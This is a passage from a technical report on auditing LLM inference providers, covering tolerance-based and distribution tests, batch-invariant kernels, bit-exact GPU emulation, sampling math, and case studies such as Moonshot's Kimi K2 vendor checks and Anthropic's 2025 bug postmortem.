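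The detectors in the experiment did better than this because they capped the scores, which makes the number of mismatched tokens matter more than the size of the gaps. The 4-bit weights changed 7 percent of the tokens and Transformers changed 5 percent, which probably explains why 4-bit weights remained detectable with every pool. The FP8 cache changed only 4 percent. Karvonen and colleagues could detect it reliably with the vLLM pool, but had difficulty once they added Transformers. They could detect the temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 only when the pool contained the matching H200 alone.

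Karvonen and colleagues suggest that in practice a verifier could skip the pool and use a deliberate fault to set its threshold. For example, it could accept deviations up to the size an FP8 cache produces and flag anything larger. This is simpler, but it can't detect FP8 caches and would still flag an honest provider that ran this model in Transformers. Calibration can't determine whether such a provider should pass, and they leave that decision to the user.

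### Excess deviation without a cause

A score above the threshold shows that the provider's system differs from the honest pool, but many causes can produce the same score. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services for Llama-3.1-8B at temperature zero, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was between those of the researchers' own BF16 and FP8-cache systems. SiliconFlow's was close to that of FP8 weights, which it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation, though their scores alone would have been equally consistent with heavy compression.

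Hardware differences can also affect how well a detection method appears to work. Activation-DiFR should not detect a wrong seed, because the seed does not affect the model's internal values. Its AUC for wrong seeds was still about 0.86, but fell to chance when Karvonen and colleagues allowed only 1 percent false alarms. They attribute similar results for cross-entropy to the experiment's design. Every faulty system ran on an H200, while the honest pool mixed several kinds of hardware, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise the hardware.

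None of their tests changed only the attention backend. TOPLOC accepted every switch between attention implementations, so a provider's outputs would probably stay within a normal tolerance if it replaced one fast backend with another. If they didn't, the verifier would have to compare them with outputs from reference systems to find out why, as in the fingerprinting methods of the previous sections.

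Formal guarantees have similar gaps. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifiable inference, certifies that a computation stayed within a tolerance. The certificate does not guarantee that two compliant systems return the same tokens or provably distinguish neighbouring number formats with the same weights. *FlashProve-Next* also cites work in which someone tampered with a model's weights so that harmless rounding differences between backends led to different outputs. Checking that the provider ran those weights correctly would not reveal the tampering.

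### Tests that need no shared seed

A verifier without seeds or fingerprints can still compare distributions. It collects many sampled replies from the provider and from a reference system, then tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token, then use these counts to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two replies from the provider agree at 14 positions on average, two from the reference at 12, and one from each at 10. The discrepancy is 14 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both systems had the same distribution, its expected value would be zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, they repeat the calculation with two sets of replies that both come from the reference.

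With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent. It was much worse at distinguishing FP16 from FP32. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports far lower power for quantized versions of smaller models, always below 20 percent and usually near 5 percent, about what false alarms alone would produce. It also reports that replies from the same model could differ considerably, even with a reputable provider.

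*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the provider. The test compares that reply with 100 replies from the reference model, scoring each by how unlikely its tokens are under that model. If the provider's reply scores higher than 97 of the 100, its rank is 0.97. Over many prompts, an honest provider's ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test checks whether they are.

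This test detected 4-bit versions of three models with moderate success but could not reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of them. It also rarely distinguished an A100 from an A6000, with rejection rates between 6 and 9 percent, close to the 5 percent expected by chance. This is useful for a verifier who wants to ignore hardware, but it makes the test poorly suited to detecting a change of attention backend. Gao and colleagues' test was more sensitive to formatting. In one case, it rejected a provider every time because the replies lacked a leading space, and the rejection rate fell to 21 percent when Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

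Their test uses at most 3,000 tokens from the provider (100 replies of 30 tokens), which is similar to what Token-DiFR needs to detect an FP8 cache. Token-DiFR's greater sensitivity therefore more likely comes from the shared seed than from the amount of text. The shared seed also saves computation, because the verifier runs one prefill pass per reply instead of generating 100 replies for comparison.

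Distribution tests also require a choice of which systems to accept. In their summer 2024 audit of 31 commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues accepted both FP32 and FP16, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This kept false alarms rare but reduced the test's power. The audit still flagged 11 endpoints.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, takes this much further. Its pool has 16 to 19 legitimate configurations per test setting, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and number formats. The test looks for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. It gives each reply a score

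z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

where sₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability of token t under the claimed model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance that this quantity would have if the model had chosen the token. The test then finds the temperature at which the scores of all replies add up to roughly zero. Honest settings tend to shift all replies together, so this step removes most of their effect, while replies from another model remain as outliers. The test counts the scores above 3 and compares the count with the highest limit that any legitimate configuration requires.

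*API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 percent on 26 honest commercial endpoints. With 200 requests, its power to detect that a provider had replaced 10 percent of its replies was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 cases. The tests by Gao and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues had no power against the main substitutes when calibrated on the same wide pool. But *API-TAIL* also failed completely in one case, when an older Qwen model of the same size, served by its developer, replaced the newer one.

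Its definition of honesty allows a choice of inference backend and even FP8 weights, so by design it should ignore most of the differences this report describes.

Other tests from 2026 need less access or use different evidence. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect service with a trusted one using only text from both, so the verifier does not have to run the model. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated short requests, which measure the average deviation, with long replies, which can reveal rare but severe deviations. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each of several software tools when given the same task.

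## Reproducing a provider's outputs bit for bit

A verifier who tolerates rounding differences also tolerates faults of the same size. An exact comparison avoids this by requiring every bit to match, but the provider and the verifier must then add all numbers in the same order. The provider can fix that order in advance by using kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, or it can use ordinary kernels and record the conditions that determined the order.

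### Kernels with a fixed order of addition

On a single GPU, normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention are the three operations in the forward pass that involve long sums. Thinking Machines rewrote all three so that the batch size cannot change how the numbers in each sum are grouped.

Normalisation divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its components, so it has to add up their squares. The invariant kernel gives each vector to one GPU processor, which computes the whole sum. In a larger batch, each processor handles more vectors. In a small batch, an ordinary kernel would split the sums to keep all the processors busy, while the invariant kernel leaves some idle.

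For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to compile one kernel, without split-K, and use it for every shape. Thinking Machines' version ran about 20 percent slower than cuBLAS, and the loss was greater in very small batches. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss with the same kernels. For one multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B, cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second and the invariant kernel reached 194. Part of this gap comes from the invariant kernel not using some features of newer GPUs, which is unrelated to invariance.

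Attention is harder, because an engine can process the same text in different pieces. For the 1,000th token, it must add numbers in the same order whether it computes the token in prefill or in decode. Thinking Machines therefore writes new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so that the kernel always processes one continuous sequence. It also fixes the number of keys in each part that the kernel handles separately. An ordinary kernel set to use four parts would divide 1,000 keys into groups of 250. With a fixed size of 256, there are three groups of 256 and one of 232.

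Fixing the number of parts would not be enough. If a kernel always split the keys into four parts, the 1,000th token would have parts of 250 keys in decode but 300 keys in the prefill of a 1,200-token text, so the boundaries would move. With a fixed size of 256 keys, the boundaries within the first 1,000 keys are at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, and the later keys, which this token may not use, contribute nothing.

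LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the engine's scheduler must also respect these boundaries. In its example, a prefill step holds up to 8,192 tokens, the parts have 2,048 keys, and two texts of 6,000 tokens arrive. The usual scheduler would process the first text and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second text's second part after 144 tokens. The position of this cut depends on the length of another user's text. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of the part size. It uses fixed part sizes with FlashInfer and Triton attention, and does not split the keys with FlashAttention-3.

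Without splitting, a few long requests can leave most of the GPU idle. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the AI company DeepSeek on its own models, solves this with two decode kernels. One processes each text on a single GPU processor. The other spreads a text over several processors, and the engine uses it for the last few requests, which would not otherwise fill the GPU. Both kernels add in the same order, so the engine can switch between them without changing any bits. DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most cases.

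### What invariance costs

Published slowdowns vary widely, partly because some sources report extra time and others report lost throughput. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured drops in throughput of up to 74 percent in *CoRun*. At 74 percent, the same work takes almost four times as long. The table converts the results to running time, where 1 is the running time in the same engine's normal mode.

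| Published | Engine and test | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | vLLM with the first invariant kernels, Qwen3-8B (Thinking Machines) | 2.1, later 1.6 |
| September 2025 | SGLang with FlashInfer or FlashAttention-3, Qwen3-8B (LMSYS) | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| January 2026 | SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests (Gond and colleagues) | 2.2 |
| August 2026 | vLLM 0.25.0, three large models (Zhao and colleagues) | up to 3.8 |

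The models and workloads differ, so the rising numbers are not evidence that the invariant kernels got slower. But nothing in them suggests that general-purpose engines have eliminated the overhead. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 milliseconds in vLLM's invariant mode, with matrix multiplication accounting for most of the increase.

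*DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its kernels as minimal, and negligible for decoding, but gives no percentages. If this description is right, most of the overhead in other implementations comes from kernels that nobody has optimised yet. However, DeepSeek wrote its kernels for one family of models, while vLLM and SGLang have to support many.

Some systems, such as CoRun, avoid invariant kernels. Most ordinary kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch as long as the batch size stays the same, so CoRun processes each prompt on its own and pads every decode batch to a fixed size, 256 in the main tests. It also stops attention from splitting the keys during decode. CoRun was 15 to 324 percent faster than vLLM's invariant mode, but with only one active request it became slower once the fixed size exceeded 64.

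LLM-42 generates tokens with ordinary kernels, recomputes them in groups of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. It does this only for requests that need reproducible replies. MarginGate reduces the work further by recomputing only where the top logits are close. This makes the text reproducible but not every logit, so a verifier could compare only tokens.

### What vLLM and SGLang now offer

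Both engines offer invariant kernels but turn them off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still described the feature as beta in November 2026. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips. The tested models include mixtures of experts such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. When several GPUs share a layer, vLLM also fixes the order in which it adds their partial results.

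SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page lists six attention backends, including FlashInfer, Triton attention, and FlashAttention 3 and 4. Prefix caching works with most of them but not with FlashInfer. Sampled replies are reproducible too if the customer sends a seed with each request.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on an H200 in BF16, comparing complete sets of logits bit for bit. The table shows how many comparisons matched when they changed the batch (out of 296) and when they computed the same position in both prefill and decode (out of 384).

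| Mode and backend | Llama-3.1-8B, batch | Llama-3.1-8B, prefill and decode | Gemma3-4B, batch | Gemma3-4B, prefill and decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 177 | 53 | 70 | 5 |
| vLLM invariant, FlashAttention-3 | 296 | 384 | 193 | 5 |
| vLLM invariant, Triton | 296 | 384 | 242 | 192 |
| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 296 | 384 | 206 | 5 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 296 | 3 | 256 | 3 |

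All four special modes were batch-invariant for Llama, but none was for Gemma. In some of Gemma's layers, each token attends only to a limited window of recent text. Whether FlashAttention-3 applies this window depends on the longest text in the batch, and applying it also changes how FlashAttention-3 divides the work. Another user's long text can therefore still change the output bits, even in these modes.

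A verifier who replays a reply in one prefill pass needs that pass to reproduce the decode logits exactly. With vLLM's invariant mode and Llama, it did so in every test. With SGLang and Triton attention, it almost never did, because SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode. The verifier therefore needs to know the model and backend as well as whether the provider runs in "deterministic mode", and should test the combination.

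Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It comes with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot change the logits if the compiler and the GPU behave as assumed. Vosti was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode but generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's invariant mode. The proof covers reproducibility but not correctness, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

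### Recording the conditions instead

Cankaya leaves the provider's kernels alone. Since ordinary inference repeats exactly under fixed conditions, the provider can run at full speed and write the conditions down. He lists five:

1. The GPU model, which determines how the tensor cores add and how the chip computes exponentials.
2. The exact weights, in the compressed format that the provider uses.
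3. The way the provider divides the model among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode.
4. The versions of all software, including CUDA, PyTorch and the attention backend, and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each forward pass.

Only the batch size changes while the server is running, and recording it adds one number per pass. If the engine mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, the provider also has to record the stage and text length of each request, which affect the shapes of the matrices. The list covers only the arithmetic, so the verifier also needs the temperature and the seed to check sampled tokens.

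Suppose the provider processed the question about England and the 1966 World Cup together with 16 other requests. The verifier sets up the same GPU model and software and runs the question in a batch of 17. The number of other requests matters but their content doesn't, so the verifier can fill the other 16 places with any text of the right length. The verifier then feeds in the provider's tokens one decode step at a time, because a single prefill pass would usually give different bits. With ordinary kernels, this makes an exact check on a GPU much slower than the tolerant checks of the previous section.

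The provider also has to keep a record for comparison. Storing every intermediate value would take far too much space, so Cankaya suggests storing a cryptographic hash of one vector, such as the last layer's output at the end of a long text. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single bit of its input changes. Nearly all of the preceding computation feeds into this vector, so most deviations will change the hash, but rounding can erase a small difference before it reaches the last layer. The hash also doesn't show how large a deviation is, so it can't be used to tell a tiny deviation from a different model.

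### Emulating the GPU on a CPU

The verifier does not necessarily need the provider's type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program, an emulator, that runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) and repeats every rounding step of the GPU:

- **Tensor cores:** The emulator adds and truncates the products as the hardware does, with a separate profile for each GPU generation.
- **Exponentials:** It looks up each result in a table recorded from the real chip. It does the same for reciprocals and for reciprocal square roots, which normalisation needs.
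- **Kernel order:** It adds the blocks of a matrix product in the same sequence as the kernel, and rounds to BF16 wherever the GPU writes a result to memory.
- **FlashAttention-2:** It carries the running totals from block to block and repeats the fused multiplication and addition that the compiler creates.

To reproduce FlashAttention-2's running total O, an emulator has to add new products directly to it, as the tensor cores do. Suppose O is 256 on an A100 and the next eight products are each 2⁻¹⁷. The tensor core aligns all nine numbers with 256 and keeps 24 binary digits after the leading digit of 256, so the smallest amount it can represent is 2⁻¹⁶. It truncates each product to zero, and O stays at 256. An emulator that summed the eight products first would get 2⁻¹⁴, and adding this to 256 in FP32 would give about 256.00006 instead of the GPU's 256.

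Small software details also affect whether outputs match bit for bit. The model marks each token's position by rotating its queries and keys. This rotation uses sines and cosines, and NVIDIA's maths library computes slightly different values for them than a CPU's does. In normalisation, the compiler replaces a division with multiplication by the reciprocal, and different versions of PyTorch add the squares in different orders.

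The matrix libraries are a bigger obstacle. Cankaya first reproduced CUTLASS, whose source code is public. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is proprietary, and he found no obvious pattern in how it chooses a kernel for a given matrix shape. So he queried cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for each shape and stored the results in a catalogue for each GPU model. The catalogued kernels he examined used only four orders of addition.

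He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B by comparing its intermediate results with those from real GPUs. Each layer of this model consists of an attention block and a small neural network.

| Part of the model | GPU | Matrix library | Tokens | Differing BF16 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention block | A100 | CUTLASS | 4,000 | 0 of 71 million |
| Neural network | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | CUTLASS | up to 8,000 | 0 |
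| Neural network | A100, L40S | cuBLAS | 100 to 4,000 | 0 |
| Neural network | H100 | cuBLAS | 250 to 4,000 | 0 |
| Neural network | H100 | cuBLAS | 100 | 37.9% in one multiplication |

The attention result is impressive because a single wrong assumption about the order of addition would probably have made many of the 71 million values differ. About 16 million of these values are outputs of FlashAttention-2, and the rest come from the surrounding matrix products and normalisation steps. At this length, cuBLAS gave the same bits as CUTLASS for those matrix products, so the result should also hold for a standard PyTorch server.

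The test covers only one layer, one text length and one type of GPU. Cankaya also ran the whole model, with all 36 layers and the final logits, on an A100 and again found no differences. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced tensor-core multiplication on a CPU, bit for bit, for 100,000 random pairs of small matrices. Their result supports Cankaya's model of the tensor cores, but they left attention to future work, so only Cankaya's own tests support the emulation of FlashAttention-2.

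### How many records to check

A verifier can't repeat all of a large provider's work, but a random sample is enough to catch a provider that falsifies even a small share of its records. If a share p of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − p, and k independently chosen records are all honest with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

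P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1 percent of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200, the probability of finding at least one false record is P = 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 percent. The total number of records does not matter, as long as it is much larger than the sample. If only 0.01 percent are false, the probability falls to 27 percent, and the verifier would need to check 32,000 records to reach 96 percent.

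Cankaya estimates the computing power needed to check a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, with requests of 6,000 tokens including the reply. Spread over a day, 3,200 checks would keep about three modern server CPUs busy if emulation were as efficient as ordinary arithmetic. He expects emulation to take at least ten times as much work, which would require about thirty CPUs.

The figure of 3,200 comes from 50 batches of 64 requests each, and requests in the same batch are not always independent draws. A provider that added a hidden request to a batch would falsify the record of the whole batch. If 0.1 percent of batches were false, checking 50 of them would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding one. The verifier can avoid this problem by choosing one request from each of 3,200 different batches. This should take the emulator about the same amount of computation, because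 it needs only the shape of a batch to reproduce one request in it.

The formula also assumes that every false record produces a mismatch. If only half of the false records change any bits, the effective p is 0.05 percent, and the probability of detection falls from 96 to 80 percent. The provider must also hand over its records and hashes before it learns which ones the verifier will check, or it could correct the false ones first.

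### Where exact checking fails

Cankaya tested only NVIDIA hardware. Xie and colleagues have described AMD's matrix units in similar detail, so an AMD version seems feasible, but someone would still have to work out AMD's kernels and libraries.

The emulator also does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest open-weight models. Cankaya read the code of one such model, Qwen3, and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks. Repeating the computation on a GPU already works for most of the mixture-of-experts models he tested.

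Proprietary kernels may be a more serious problem than Cankaya's tests suggest. The mismatch on the H100 came from nvjet, a family of closed NVIDIA kernels that cuBLAS sometimes uses for texts of fewer than about 250 tokens. Cankaya calls this an edge case that disappears with longer texts. But in decode, a batch of 100 requests gives cuBLAS as many rows as a 100-token prompt, so these kernels could be common in the stage that produces most of a reply. The emulator tests also processed whole texts, as in prefill, and did not cover the decode kernels that split the keys. For now, a verifier checking an H100 server would do better to repeat the computation on another H100 than to emulate it.

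A provider whose kernels use atomic additions must switch to other kernels for exact checking to work. Atomic additions are more common in training. DeepSeek replaced them there by having each GPU processor keep its own subtotal, then adding the subtotals in a fixed order.

The verifier also depends on a record that the provider wrote. If the bits match, the record is consistent with the outputs, but the provider may have run other computations that it never recorded, on the same GPUs at other times or on different machines. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore describes a system that combines recomputation with devices that monitor the servers' network traffic. Both parties contribute computers that they trust for the recomputation, and they compare the results. Such a system would give the verifier evidence, independent of the provider's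 record, of what went in and out of the servers.

### What invariant kernels hide

With batch-invariant kernels, the provider doesn't need to record the batch size, but the verifier can't use the outputs to check it either. Suppose a provider reports a batch of 16 requests but secretly processed a 17th for its own purposes. A verifier who recomputes the batch with only the 16 reported requests would often get different results if the kernels were ordinary, but identical results if they were batch-invariant.

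CoRun has the same effect. It always computes 256 rows in decode, so a hidden request in an unused row would leave the other results unchanged. Ordinary engines sometimes allow this too. Zhao and colleagues describe an engine that has prepared its kernels for 32 tokens and adds an empty one when only 31 arrive. A provider could put a hidden request there, and the matrix multiplications would not reveal it.

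An invariant server suits customers who want the same reply every time and verifiers who only need to check whether the provider ran the right model. But under an agreement that limits how much computation a country may do, the number of requests could be what the verifier checks. Cankaya suggests that such an agreement could require kernels whose outputs depend on the batch size. The provider would then keep the speed of ordinary kernels, but its customers' replies would still vary with the load.

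### What a match and a mismatch prove

A deterministic computation always produces the same result for a given input and configuration. A single mismatched bit therefore proves that the provider did not run the recorded computation, as long as the verifier's copy is correct and no kernel uses atomic additions. By contrast, the tolerant checks in the previous section needed hundreds or thousands of tokens to detect a small fault.

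The verifier cannot tell from the mismatch alone which part of the record is wrong or whether the provider meant to deceive, because an unrecorded CUDA update and a secretly compressed model both fail the test. To look for the cause, the verifier can change one condition at a time, such as the batch size or the attention backend, until the bits match.

A match is weaker evidence, because every configuration in the same equivalence class would produce the same outputs. For example, a provider that claims to use an H200 and passes the check may have used an H100. It could also have used a completely different chip that imitates the H200's rounding, as the emulator does, although this would normally be too slow to be worthwhile.

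Checking more requests can narrow the class of configurations that fit the outputs. Two batch sizes that agree at one text length may differ at another, so a provider that misreports the batch size is unlikely to match every time. Other ambiguities remain however many requests the verifier checks. For example, placing successive layers of a model on different GPUs does not change any sum, so the verifier cannot tell from the outputs how many GPUs share the layers in this way.

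## What an audit of a deployed server can establish

An auditor has to decide which question to answer before choosing a method, because evidence that answers one question can be useless for another. The table covers four common questions. In the first three rows, a positive result means the auditor recognised a backend, noticed a change or measured an excess deviation. In the last row, it means the bits matched.

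| Question | Access needed | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which backend is running? | Text or log-probabilities, and reference systems running the same model | The server resembles one reference system more than the others | Whether the real backend was among the references; whether the engine, GPU or batch size caused the resemblance |
| Did the backend change? | Text or log-probabilities from before and after | Outputs shifted by more than their usual variation | Whether the backend, the weights, the system prompt or the hardware changed |
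| Did the provider reduce precision? | The weights, and either replies at temperature zero, replies with known seeds, or activation fingerprints | Outputs deviate more than those of the systems the auditor accepts | Whether the cause is compression, another fault or an unusual but honest implementation |
| Did the provider use the declared configuration? | The weights and full records, including hashes | The declared configuration produces exactly these outputs | Other configurations with identical bits; computations missing from the records |

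Detecting a change requires the least access, since the auditor only compares a server's outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, using prompts whose top two first tokens were nearly tied. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. They found eight lasting changes. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, according to its public changelog. The test alone could not have distinguished this substitution from a change of kernel.

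### Kimi K2 at different vendors

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Developers use it for agents, which call software tools by writing requests in a fixed format. After complaints about tool calls at other vendors, Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each vendor and compared the replies with those of its own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025) reports two measures. The first is a similarity score,

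F1 = 2C/(V + M)

where V is the number of requests on which the vendor's model called a tool, M is the number on which Moonshot's did, and C is the number on which both did. The second, schema accuracy, is the share of the vendor's tool calls that follow the required format. The results below are from November 2025.

| | K2 0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity when Moonshot retested its own service | 84% | 76% |
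| Lowest similarity Moonshot accepts | 80% | 73% |
| Vendors below this limit | Groq (69.5%), Nebius (50.6%) | NovitaAI (72.2%), Chutes (68.1%) |
| Range of schema accuracy | 72–100% | 83–100% |

The similarity score is coarse. On K2 Thinking, Moonshot's service called a tool 1,958 times, so a vendor whose model called one on all 4,000 requests would still score about 66 percent. Chutes' model made 3,657 calls, which is very different from Moonshot's behavior, yet its score is only five points below the limit.

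Rounding probably explains little of this. Moonshot AI advises vendors to install newer software, correct the format of the labels attached to earlier tool calls, and add guided encoding, which prevents the model from choosing tokens that break the required format. Moonshot's own service corrected the labels automatically, so its customers never saw that problem. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends model files with updated chat templates, which control how an engine turns a conversation into tokens. In Moonshot's test of K2 0905, vLLM and SGLang reached schema accuracies of only 76 and 73 percent. Four commercial vendors scored between 72 and 73 percent and may simply have installed standard software.

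Moonshot has since widened its tests. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), published with the Kimi K2.6 model, wrong decoding parameters caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. Moonshot's interface now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. The new verifier first checks whether a vendor enforces such settings, then runs five benchmarks. Two test image input, one tests tool calls and one tests programming. The fifth, a mathematics competition with long answers, is meant to expose cache errors and damage from compression that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and it plans a public leaderboard.

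Anyone with enough GPUs could have checked these vendors by recomputation, because the weights are public. Replaying replies generated at temperature zero would probably have exposed a wrong chat template, as it did for two providers of Llama-3.1-8B, but the score would have looked much like a compressed model's. A backend classifier would not have helped, since a vendor can run the expected backend with a broken template. A vendor that followed Moonshot's advice to use guided encoding would sometimes skip the model's highest-scoring token, and would look faulty under recomputation unless the verifier applied the same restriction. Counting malformed tool calls needs no reference system and is the better test for this fault.

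### Anthropic's three bugs

Three overlapping faults lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- **Routing:** Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long texts. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change in load balancing.
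- **Corrupted output:** A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English reply.
- **Token selection:** A compiler bug on TPUs made the program overlook the most probable tokens. Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

Numerical precision contributed to the token-selection fault. Claude's next-token probabilities were in BF16, but the TPU's vector unit works in FP32, so the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then ran at different precisions and could disagree, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic found this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which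 had also been hiding a worse bug in a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic switched to an exact search and moved more operations to FP32.

The precision mismatch caused the 2024 fault, and the approximate search caused the 2025 fault. *DiFR* attributes the Thai and Chinese characters to the missing top tokens, but Anthropic traces them to a separate misconfiguration.

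Customers had little chance of diagnosing any of this. They could not recompute Claude's outputs without the weights, and Anthropic did not return log-probabilities. They could test for changes in the text of replies, but this was not well suited to detecting the routing fault. The method of Chauvin and colleagues sends 15 requests per check. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted independently, there is an 11 percent chance that a check includes at least one of them. If 16 percent are misrouted, the chance is 93 percent, but the method raises an alarm only for a large shift that lasts at least four days, so a few odd replies would not trigger it. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky": follow-up requests tended to reach the same server, so one customer could see the fault constantly while another never saw it.

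Anthropic could have replayed responses with known seeds on a trusted implementation. Corrupted output and missing top tokens should both produce very high Token-DiFR scores, because the server returned tokens that a correct server would almost never choose. Anthropic's benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, but scoring each token would avoid this problem. Replay might also have caught the routing fault, depending on how much the long-text servers' computation differed, which Anthropic does not describe.

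Bit-for-bit recomputation might not have caught the token-selection bug. A verifier who copied the declared configuration exactly would also have copied the faulty compiler, and might have reproduced the wrong tokens and reported a match. Comparison with an independent implementation would have been more useful, since the same code gave correct results on CPUs. An exact match is evidence that the provider used the declared configuration, but that configuration can still contain a bug.

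### Why a new backend is not misconduct

If an audit establishes that a provider moved from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, the change may still be legitimate. Providers switch kernels to serve requests faster, or because an engine update changed the default. Customer contracts rarely name an attention backend, and *TAO* treats the reordering of sums in vendors' kernels as legitimate. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims to give users the same quality on all of them, which does not require bitwise identical results.

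When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about shifts in their log-probabilities, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because such changes can make research impossible to reproduce. This is a good argument for public changelogs, but updating a kernel without disclosing it is not fraud.

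The backend or hardware matters more if the provider made a promise about it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a customer may be paying for an expensive GPU and getting a cheaper one, or that a provider may use machines that lack the agreed security features or are in a location the agreement excludes. Numerical fingerprints could give a first hint that the GPU is different, but they can't show where it is.

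### How often a flagged server is at fault

A test that is nearly always right can still accuse many honest providers if few providers deviate. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 percent of servers deviate from their declared configuration and that a test gives the right answer 97 percent of the time, for deviating and honest servers alike. Out of 10,000 servers, 500 deviate and the test flags 485 of them. It also flags 285 of the 9,500 honest ones. The probability that a flagged server deviates is therefore

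485/(485 + 285) = 0.63

If a second, independent test also flags the server, the probability rises to 0.98. Repeating the same test may add much less evidence. An honest provider with an unusual kernel will deviate from the reference every time, so the test's errors are not independent. The auditor would do better to use a different kind of test or ask the provider for its software versions.

Auditors also rarely know their false-alarm rate precisely. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks which model an endpoint serves by asking about facts at the edge of the model's knowledge, where its answers are repeatable even when wrong. The test detected all 155 of the substitutions they considered economically relevant and rejected none of 16 honest controls. It then flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field. With no false alarms in 16 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high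 as 17 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, the test would flag about 5 of 28 honest endpoints, so some of the seven may be honest.

### Obstacles and partial remedies

An auditor can't replay a model whose weights only the provider has. One remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that produces a signed record of the software and weights it loaded. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100. Throughput fell by 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 percent with one. If the signed record covers the attention library, it also identifies the backend without fingerprinting. But the provider has to offer the signed record, and the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

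Other proposals let the provider prove its work without publishing the model. *IMMACULATE* uses verifiable computation meant to keep the weights and internal values confidential. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a verifier recomputes blocks of layers and compares the results with recorded activations. Longer blocks led to larger numerical errors, so the verifier needs a wider tolerance for them.

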